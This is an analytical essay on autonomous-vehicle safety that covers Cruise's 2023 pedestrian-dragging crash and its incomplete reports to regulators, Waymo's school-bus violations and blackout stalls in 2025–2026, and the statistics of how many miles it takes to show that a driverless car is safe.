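Most human drivers would probably have hit her as well. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake from that speed, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman objects that the report uses different standards for the taxi's acceleration and its braking. It justifies the acceleration towards a pedestrian on the grounds that a computer can predict she will be out of the way, but measures the late braking against a person's reaction time.

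### Why the taxi started moving again

After the collision, the software tried to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition, the stable stop expected of an automated vehicle that cannot safely continue its trip. Koopman points out that the industry's definition does not require the remaining risk to be as small as possible. Cruise's cars could either stop immediately or first drive to the edge of the road, which Cruise called an outermost lane stop. The software chose between them according to how severe it rated the collision, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit.

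The software estimated the pedestrian's position from tracking data recorded just before the impact. She was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. They could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded her as beside the car and the collision as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed the taxi to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

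Pulling over protects other traffic from a stationary car, and protects the car from other traffic. After a collision, the person in greatest danger may be under the wheels. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, H the harm done by moving the car in that case, and R the harm that clearing the lane would prevent. Moving is the safer choice only if

p × H < R.

Blocking a lane for a minute on a street with a 25 mph limit poses a modest danger. If moving onto a trapped person is a thousand times as harmful, the car should stay stopped unless the chance that someone is trapped is below one in a thousand. The chance was much higher than that for the taxi, which had just hit something that its software had to treat as a pedestrian.

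According to Exponent, the software responded the same way after hitting a recognised pedestrian as after hitting any other object that was not a vehicle. So better recognition of the pedestrian would not by itself have kept the taxi still. Cruise had therefore decided in advance that a car could drive on after hitting a pedestrian with its side.

The taxi stopped after 20 feet mainly by luck. The pedestrian's body made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the car's systems mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the technology writer Luu's notes on the investigation. Without that mistake, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

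Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and nothing relevant in the maintenance records. The sensors measured what was within their reach, and the software carried out the response Cruise had specified for a side impact. The dragging was therefore a functional insufficiency, because the design could not handle a person lying under the front of the car. The map error is a more ordinary mistake, but a car that needs a perfect map to avoid driving over someone also has a design problem. Cruise later changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision.

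Cruise employees later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence of events was strange, but engineers do not need to foresee it to ask what the car should do if it has hit someone and lost track of them.

### Remote assistance and the people at the scene

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. They did not watch the taxis continuously and intervened only when a car's software requested help. In this case, the taxi opened a connection but began to pull over before they responded.

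Staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, so if the car had waited about three seconds after first stopping, a person could have helped decide whether it should move again. One operator recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a possible injury until a person has assessed the scene. That seems right, but it would not guarantee a good decision, because the remote assistance centre classified this crash as a "minor collision". Koopman also argues that a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. A person in the car would have felt the impact, and even Exponent says that an attentive driver would not have continued without investigating.

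Because nobody was in the car, people outside the company had to do part of Cruise's work. A bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Fire crews spoke through the car to staff in Arizona, telling them several times to disable it and make sure it would not move. The crews then lifted it off the woman with heavy rescue tools. The first of Cruise's own support workers arrived 10 to 15 minutes after the crash.

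The injured pedestrian, the bystanders and the rescuers had not joined a trial of driverless cars. A test without a driver requires bystanders to notice and report emergencies, and rescuers to work beside a car that someone in another state has promised to keep still. Pedestrians must also rely on software to cope with their mistakes, such as crossing against the signal.

### How much the Nissan's driver explains

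San Francisco police judged the Nissan's hit-and-run driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for breaking the traffic code. Quinn Emanuel correctly writes that the accident would never have occurred without that driver, but this doesn't make the driver the cause of everything that followed.

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, which put the woman in front of the taxi. The second collision had several causes, including the Nissan, the taxi's acceleration and its late braking. The dragging began after the taxi had come to a complete stop, when the Nissan was no longer affecting her. It would not have happened if Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was. The published reports do not separate her injuries by event, so they do not show how much the dragging worsened her condition, though Koopman has no doubt that it made it severely worse.

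One reason to test cars on public roads is to find out how they respond to the many dangerous situations that other people create there. A company that sets aside every incident another person began discards much of what it could learn from the test. Ignoring the other person's role is also misleading. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, worries that people now remember only that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and forget the human driver who hit her and fled.

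### What Cruise told the authorities

On the night of the crash, news reports blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its managers concentrated on correcting the reports. "We are under siege," one vice president wrote. Shortly after midnight, the communications staff, who did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement for reporters saying that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

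At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved again. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered this, and the full 45-second video appeared in the chat at 6:28. Senior leaders then decided not to correct the public statement. Into the afternoon, the communications staff kept falsely telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop. Their vice president wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

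Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". Its staff would answer questions about the dragging but would not bring it up.

| Audience | What Cruise presented on October 3 | How the dragging came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended at the taxi's impact, and the statement about a complete stop | A magazine reported it on October 6, citing a local politician |
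| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | They noticed it and asked |
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, then the full file three hours later | Its staff watched the file |
| DMV | Disputed: Cruise says the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says a video that ended at the first stop | Another agency told the DMV |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the video on October 19, with a written summary that still left it out |

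Before the meeting with NHTSA, a Cruise lawyer described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". During the meeting, the engineering director and the regulators discussed that a car should not move with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody from Cruise said that this car had done so. After the DMV meeting, a participant said that Cruise had "dodged a bullet", according to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed.

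Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse, because internet connection problems could not explain what was left out. NHTSA requires the reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and Koopman notes that a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a narrative that omitted it. Cruise repeated that narrative in its ten-day report and added that there were no updates. It did not mention that the car had pulled the woman forward until its 30-day report, after General Motors had urged it to do so and the DMV had suspended its permits.

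Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to hide it. However, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and resolved a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. This does not strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, which Cruise's summary applies to the spoken briefings, because the charge concerned a written record. Still, the admission makes it difficult to blame the whole affair on a bad internet connection.

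### The suspension and the end of the taxi business

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in California. The department said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of the whole fleet, and that Cruise had hindered its oversight by not disclosing the second movement. Cruise soon paused driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. The chief executive and other senior managers left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

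The fines were small for a company of this size. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete reports and to submit a plan for improving them (Fortune, 2024). Motor Authority reports that it also had to meet with NHTSA every quarter for at least two years. That November, Cruise received a $500,000 fine in the criminal case under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). It had also offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's complaint. By comparison, the pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

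Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas by autumn 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. In December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason. Koopman argues that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far more than the crash did.

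### Why incident reports protect the public

On the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record and calling the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. By the 3/n rule, that record could rule out only injury rates above about one in 1.7 million miles, and it included no earlier case showing what a car would do with a person underneath it.

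Cruise's driverless taxis stayed on San Francisco's streets with a known flaw for another three weeks. The DMV had the power to stop them on October 3 but lacked the facts it needed to do so. Unlike a safety driver, who can react to what happens in front of the car, a regulator depends largely on what the company reports. An incomplete report therefore removes one of the test's safeguards, even if the software and permits have not changed.

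One Cruise official defended the briefings on the grounds that NHTSA could have asked questions after receiving the video. However, a Cruise vice president who showed the video to the mayor's office said she had not noticed the dragging herself, though other employees who watched it without interruptions that afternoon found the second movement obvious. Companies should tell regulators about a serious injury directly, because viewers can miss it in a video, especially over a poor home internet connection.

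Companies have reasons to say as little as possible about a crash, since a full account can bring bad publicity and a suspension. Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and perhaps more open than at most large companies. That may be so, but most software companies' mistakes don't leave a pedestrian trapped under a car. A legal duty to report takes the decision to disclose away from managers worried about bad publicity. It works only if the penalty for a false report is worse than the consequences of an honest one, and prosecutors also need to leave companies a reason to come forward. According to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*, officials cited Cruise's prompt internal investigation and offer of cooperation in explaining the deferred prosecution.

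## Waymo's taxis, school buses and dark traffic signals, 2025–2026

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept expanding after Cruise gave up on taxis. By July 2025 its automated driving system had covered 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Its taxis were legally past the testing stage and carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But Waymo kept changing the software, and each new version could behave in ways its engineers had not seen. A version from August 2025 made some taxis drive past school buses while children were getting on or off.

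### The rule for a stopped school bus

When an American school bus stops for children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper and makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. On an undivided road, oncoming drivers must stop too.

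A car may usually pass a stopped city bus or delivery van once the next lane is clear. At a school bus it has to wait even if the lane is empty, because a child could walk out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a lidar can see. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 0.7 g needs about 34 feet to stop from 20 mph and about five feet from 5 mph. At 20 mph, braking alone would not prevent a collision with a child who stepped out 20 feet ahead.

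### From the first reports to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that had its lights flashing and both arms out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a local television station aired a video that month of a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. The agency knew of only one incident, but thought it very likely that a fleet driving so many miles had done the same thing before.

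The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the cause in its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep taxis from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August 20 release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Nothing was broken, so this was another functional insufficiency. As with Cruise's rule for pulling over, a feature meant to keep traffic moving made the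 car move when staying still was safer.

Waymo's engineers noticed that the taxis were passing school buses more often, and found the cause in October. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

Five of the Austin violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter to the district. The district's general counsel then demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo was still installing its fix for most of that period, so the five violations do not prove that the fix had failed. The demand was still reasonable, because limiting the taxis' operational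 design domain by time of day would have removed most of their exposure to school buses while leaving Waymo nearly 16 hours a day to operate.

The district could ask Waymo to suspend service but could not order it to. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

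On December 10, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It had finished installing the fix three weeks earlier, so no car had to go to a workshop. The recall still put an account of the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The citations were a weak deterrent. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so 12 of them would come to $3,600. NHTSA can threaten much larger penalties. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked about the school bus incidents, the agency warned Waymo that failing to answer promptly and fully could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

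### Why 100 million miles did not reveal the fault

Waymo's cars completed those 100 million miles before the August release existed, so the record covered only earlier software. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on September 22, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet.

Mileage is also a poor measure of experience with school buses. Suppose a taxi meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, and the new software handles one such meeting in 20 wrongly. A test of 50,000 miles, the minimum for each Californian test phase, would include about five stopped buses. The chance of missing the fault is then

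(1 − 1/20)^5 ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. If the company first installs the software on a tenth of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, those cars meet about 20 buses in the first week, and the chance of missing the fault is still 36%. Once the whole fleet has the software, it makes about ten such mistakes a week. These numbers are invented, but NHTSA asked Waymo for the real number of encounters because the number of violations means little without it.

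The calculation also assumes the company tests at the right times. A car can drive many miles at night, at weekends or in July and rarely meet a school bus with its stop arm out.

The traffic code covers this situation, so Waymo's engineers could have anticipated it and staged it with a borrowed bus. But a simple test might have missed the fault, which appeared only when the software calculated that the taxi was in the bus's way. The fault was a side effect of changing the software's predictions about other road users, a change that seemed to have little to do with school buses. To catch it before release, the engineers would have needed to rerun many variations of the bus stop after making that change.

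Violations are also hard to notice. A taxi that passes a school bus smoothly, without crashing or braking hard, can appear in the records to have driven well. Waymo's monitoring detected the September 22 event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. Much of the outside evidence came from video, including footage from cameras on Austin's buses. Los Angeles schools told Education Week (2026) that they had no documented violations. That may be because the taxis drove better there or because fewer people were recording them.

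### Violations after the fix

In December 2025, Waymo tested its cars with Austin's school buses, according to The Daily Perspective's *When Training Fails* (2026), but the violations continued. By mid-January the district had counted 24.

One of them, on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a bus picking up students on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

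The November fix addressed the software's tendency to move out of a bus's way, so it could not prevent a remote agent in Michigan from giving the wrong answer. The taxi had stopped correctly, but the agent's answer, meant as a safeguard in doubtful cases, led it to drive on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent gave that answer. NHTSA had asked about this risk in December, when it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

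Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Four passed while the taxi was stopped, and the fifth followed the taxi past the bus. This gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But judging whether the taxis do better requires knowing what share of stopped buses each group passes illegally. Videos of violations cannot show this because they leave out the buses for which everyone waited.

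On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, and closed its earlier inquiry. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The published counts cover different things.

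| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Violations by late November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the software fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| NHTSA | Incidents it identified, most of them after the fix | Confidential |

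At most ten of Austin's 24 violations could have happened after November 17, so the majority NHTSA refers to must include incidents from later months or other cities.

A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have had some effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 more passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the weekly rate of incidents had stayed constant, about 80% of them would have come after the fix. A bare majority would mean the rate had fallen by about three quarters. But if NHTSA stopped counting in January, a majority would mean the rate had risen. NHTSA's totals could settle this, but the agency keeps them confidential.

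Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act. The query remains open, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. If it does find that, it could demand a new or wider recall.

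No published account of the school bus incidents reports a collision. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo taxi hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians worked normally while its cars passed the buses. This lowers the risk to a child in plain view, but the rule against passing a stopped school bus also protects children hidden by the bus. Austin and Atlanta documented 30 violations. By the 3/n rule, 30 passes without a collision can rule out only a collision rate above one in ten. The real risk per pass is surely much lower, but 30 passes are too few to show it.

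### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across a large area. Some Waymo taxis stopped at the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

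Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion.

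A small increase in demand can cause a large backlog. Suppose that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute, waits are usually short. If 15 arrive each minute, the backlog after t minutes is

(15 − 10) × t,

so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait about ten minutes for its answer. In practice the number of cars limits the queue, but cars that block a junction can also cause others to ask for help. This is why Waymo's experience with smaller power cuts, in which it says the confirmation checks worked well, was a poor guide to a large one.

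Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that got stuck. Hoodline's *Waymos Froze During the SF Blackout* (2025), an AI-assisted article on a local news site, puts it at "hundreds". The article is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible given the size of the backlog. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the power cut, probably rightly, since police had to direct traffic by hand. After the city's Department of Emergency Management advised people to stay home, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

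Waymo could have found this weakness without involving bystanders, by sending its remote staff several hundred simulated requests at once and measuring how long they took to answer. Testing one car at one dark signal, even 7,000 times, would not reveal the weakness, because each crossing can go well as long as few cars need help at the same time.

Three days later, Waymo announced that it was giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The software change should shorten the queue, but it may also remove some human checks on whether it is safe to go, which Waymo says it introduced out of caution when its service was young. The next large power cut will test whether cars can safely do without those checks while other people are using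 the junctions.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Human drivers also make mistakes at school buses and dark signals, but mostly independently of one another. If 1,000 drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of stalling in a junction on a given evening, one stalls per evening on average, and even 20 stalling on the same evening is extremely unlikely. If 1,000 taxis run the same software, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each evening that conditions make all of them stall, the average is also one per evening. But all 1,000 taxis stall together on about one evening in 1,000, and none stall on the others.

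A per-mile safety average, such as Waymo's overall crash record, does not distinguish a fleet whose cars stall one at a time from one whose cars stall all at once. Other drivers can get around one stalled car, and a tow truck can remove it, but a thousand could block ambulances across a whole district. A regulator can limit this risk by capping the number of cars in one area, or by requiring a company to show that its remote staff could handle a surge in requests for help.

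The taxis in the school bus case shared a software release, while those in San Francisco shared a pool of remote staff, and all needed help at the same time because they depended on the same traffic signals. Separate software in each taxi would not have shortened the queue if every car still needed the same staff. The taxis also depend on the phone network. Waymo does not blame it for the delays in December, but a power cut can disable phone masts as well as traffic lights, and a car that has lost its connection cannot contact remote staff.

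Because its cars share software, Waymo was able to change the behaviour of more than 3,000 of them within 12 days, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. But an update can spread a new fault as quickly as a repair, so each one is a further experiment on the public. The November update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which makes it harder to tell from the later incidents which part worked.

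Engineers can limit the harm by installing an update on a few cars first, as Waymo did with the November fix. This helps only if those cars meet the relevant situation and somebody checks what they do there. For school buses, that means driving during term, in the hours when children travel, and reviewing every stop instead of waiting for a citation. The company also needs to keep the previous version ready to restore if the new one does worse. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, about five times its present size, according to a headline in Claims Journal. With the same software and mix of streets, a fault like the one from August 2025 would then produce about five times as many violations in the time it takes to find it.

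## How much driving shows that a driverless car is safe: Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's main public evidence that its taxis are safe is their crash record over hundreds of millions of miles. Tesla began its taxi service later, and its taxis have driven far fewer miles. It has also disclosed less about that driving. Rarer harms take more miles to measure, and deaths are so rare that even a very long record shows little about the risk of death.

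### The arithmetic of rare deaths

The 3/n rule of thumb follows from a short calculation. Suppose people die in crashes involving a fleet's cars at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). If that chance is below 5%, a clean record makes the rate r implausible. The highest rate that a clean record cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

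e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need

n = 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

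The American rate is now almost the same as it was then. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, part of a separate series of estimates, puts the rate at 1.12.

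A car that is as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test. At the human rate, there are three deaths on average in 272 million miles, so the chance of having none is 5%. A car twice as safe as a human driver has a 22% chance of passing, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. One death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles, but it would not show that the car is dangerous.

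Companies usually want to show that their cars are safer than people, which can take far more driving. Suppose a car is 20% safer, with 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 272 million miles, human drivers would average 3 deaths and the car 2.4, and chance alone easily produces a gap that small. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, the company needs roughly

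n = c × ((1.64 + 0.84)/(h − c))²

miles, where h is the human death rate and c is the car's. The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 95% and the 80%. The result is about 11 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would need about 55 years.

### Why the evidence comes too late

According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said in 2016 that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before its release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades and sometimes centuries to drive enough miles.

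A company needs evidence of safety to justify exposing the public to its cars, but it gets most of the direct evidence by exposing the public. If its cars turn out to be twice as deadly as human drivers, there will be about six deaths over the 272 million miles, compared with about three if humans had driven the same distance. About three more people would therefore have died in the course of getting a clear answer.

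Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, where Kalra and Paddock also worked, in which more people die if deployment waits for a nearly perfect system than if it starts early with one slightly better than human drivers. But someone must first show that the early system is at least that good, and this takes a great many miles of driving.

### Counting smaller crashes

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, Bishop calculated that a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human-driven one.

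The benchmarks Waymo uses for human drivers in its cities show how much the choice of outcome matters. The last row uses the national death rate for 2025.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
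| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop that the million miles count only if the car faces the same conditions as the human drivers, and just as often. A company that tests in sunny suburbs can easily fail that requirement.

Data on smaller crashes is also useful only if it predicts deaths, and a driverless car may crash in different ways from a human driver. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents before the death in Tempe, most of them rear-end collisions. Counting those would have given little warning that the software could not track a pedestrian crossing a road. A low rate of injury crashes is therefore good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths.

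### Simulation and expansion in stages

Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is a good way to test whether the software would avoid people's mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, such as driving around a school bus to get out of its way.

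Simulation and track tests can still reduce the number of miles a company needs. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list, describes research on how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Its writer considers this approach more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions.

An invented example shows how this works. Engineers are 90% sure that their car has a death rate of 0.3 per 100 million miles. They see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it ten times as deadly as a human driver, or 11 per 100 million. The car then drives 50 million miles without a death. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw becomes

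(0.1 × e^(−5.5))/(0.1 × e^(−5.5) + 0.9 × e^(−0.15)) ≈ 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. If the flaw would make the car only twice as deadly as a human driver, the same 50 million miles reduce its probability from 10% to about 4%. Driving exposes a terrible car quickly and a slightly bad one slowly.

The answer also depends on the engineers' starting confidence of 90%, which they have to justify with their earlier tests. Had they started at 50%, the 50 million miles would have left a 28% probability that the car was twice as deadly as a human driver. The mailing-list post makes the same point, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

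Expanding in stages limits the damage in the meantime. A car with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would have nearly four of them in its first 100,000 miles, so a company that starts with a few cars and looks closely at every crash could stop a very dangerous design early. The method works less well for rare faults, which can easily fail to show up in a small fleet.

Each stage also brings new conditions, and hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars drive at 65 mph. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because its cars have driven too little on them. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (Focal News, 2026), a local news article, mentions that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in November.

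### Whether old miles count after an update

Waymo adds up all its driverless miles, whichever software the cars were running. It says that dividing the miles by software version would leave too few per version for reliable statistics, and that researchers commonly group different versions when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's cars have also driven more than 60% of the miles since July 2025, so the total mostly reflects recent driving.

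Grouping software versions is a reasonable way to estimate the average effect of a technology, but a poor way to decide whether the newest version is safe, because the average can hide a bad version. The software that made Waymo's taxis pass school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it accounts for about 18 million miles, only 7% of the total. If that version had doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, still 81% below the human benchmark.

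Waymo agrees that its crash record and the safety of its next release are separate questions. It decides whether to release new software by running it through internal tests with fixed criteria, then uses the crash record to check whether those decisions were sound. The public can see the crash record in detail but has to trust Waymo much more about the internal tests.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

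By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 180 instead of 1,020. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, three instead of 58. If we treat the human rate as known, the 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and about 85% to 99% for the serious ones. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

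Figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Humans would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

The size of the improvement varies by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for eight types of injury crash:

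| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
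| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to mostly overcome Kalra and Paddock's problem when measuring injuries. A 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found very similar reductions in injury crashes. According to Waymo's summary, these were 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections. The reductions have lasted while the distance driven has grown almost fivefold.

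Waymo's safety advantage remains large after considering three objections to the comparison. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. However, airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too, and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was also 82% lower. The cars are also newer than average, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models.

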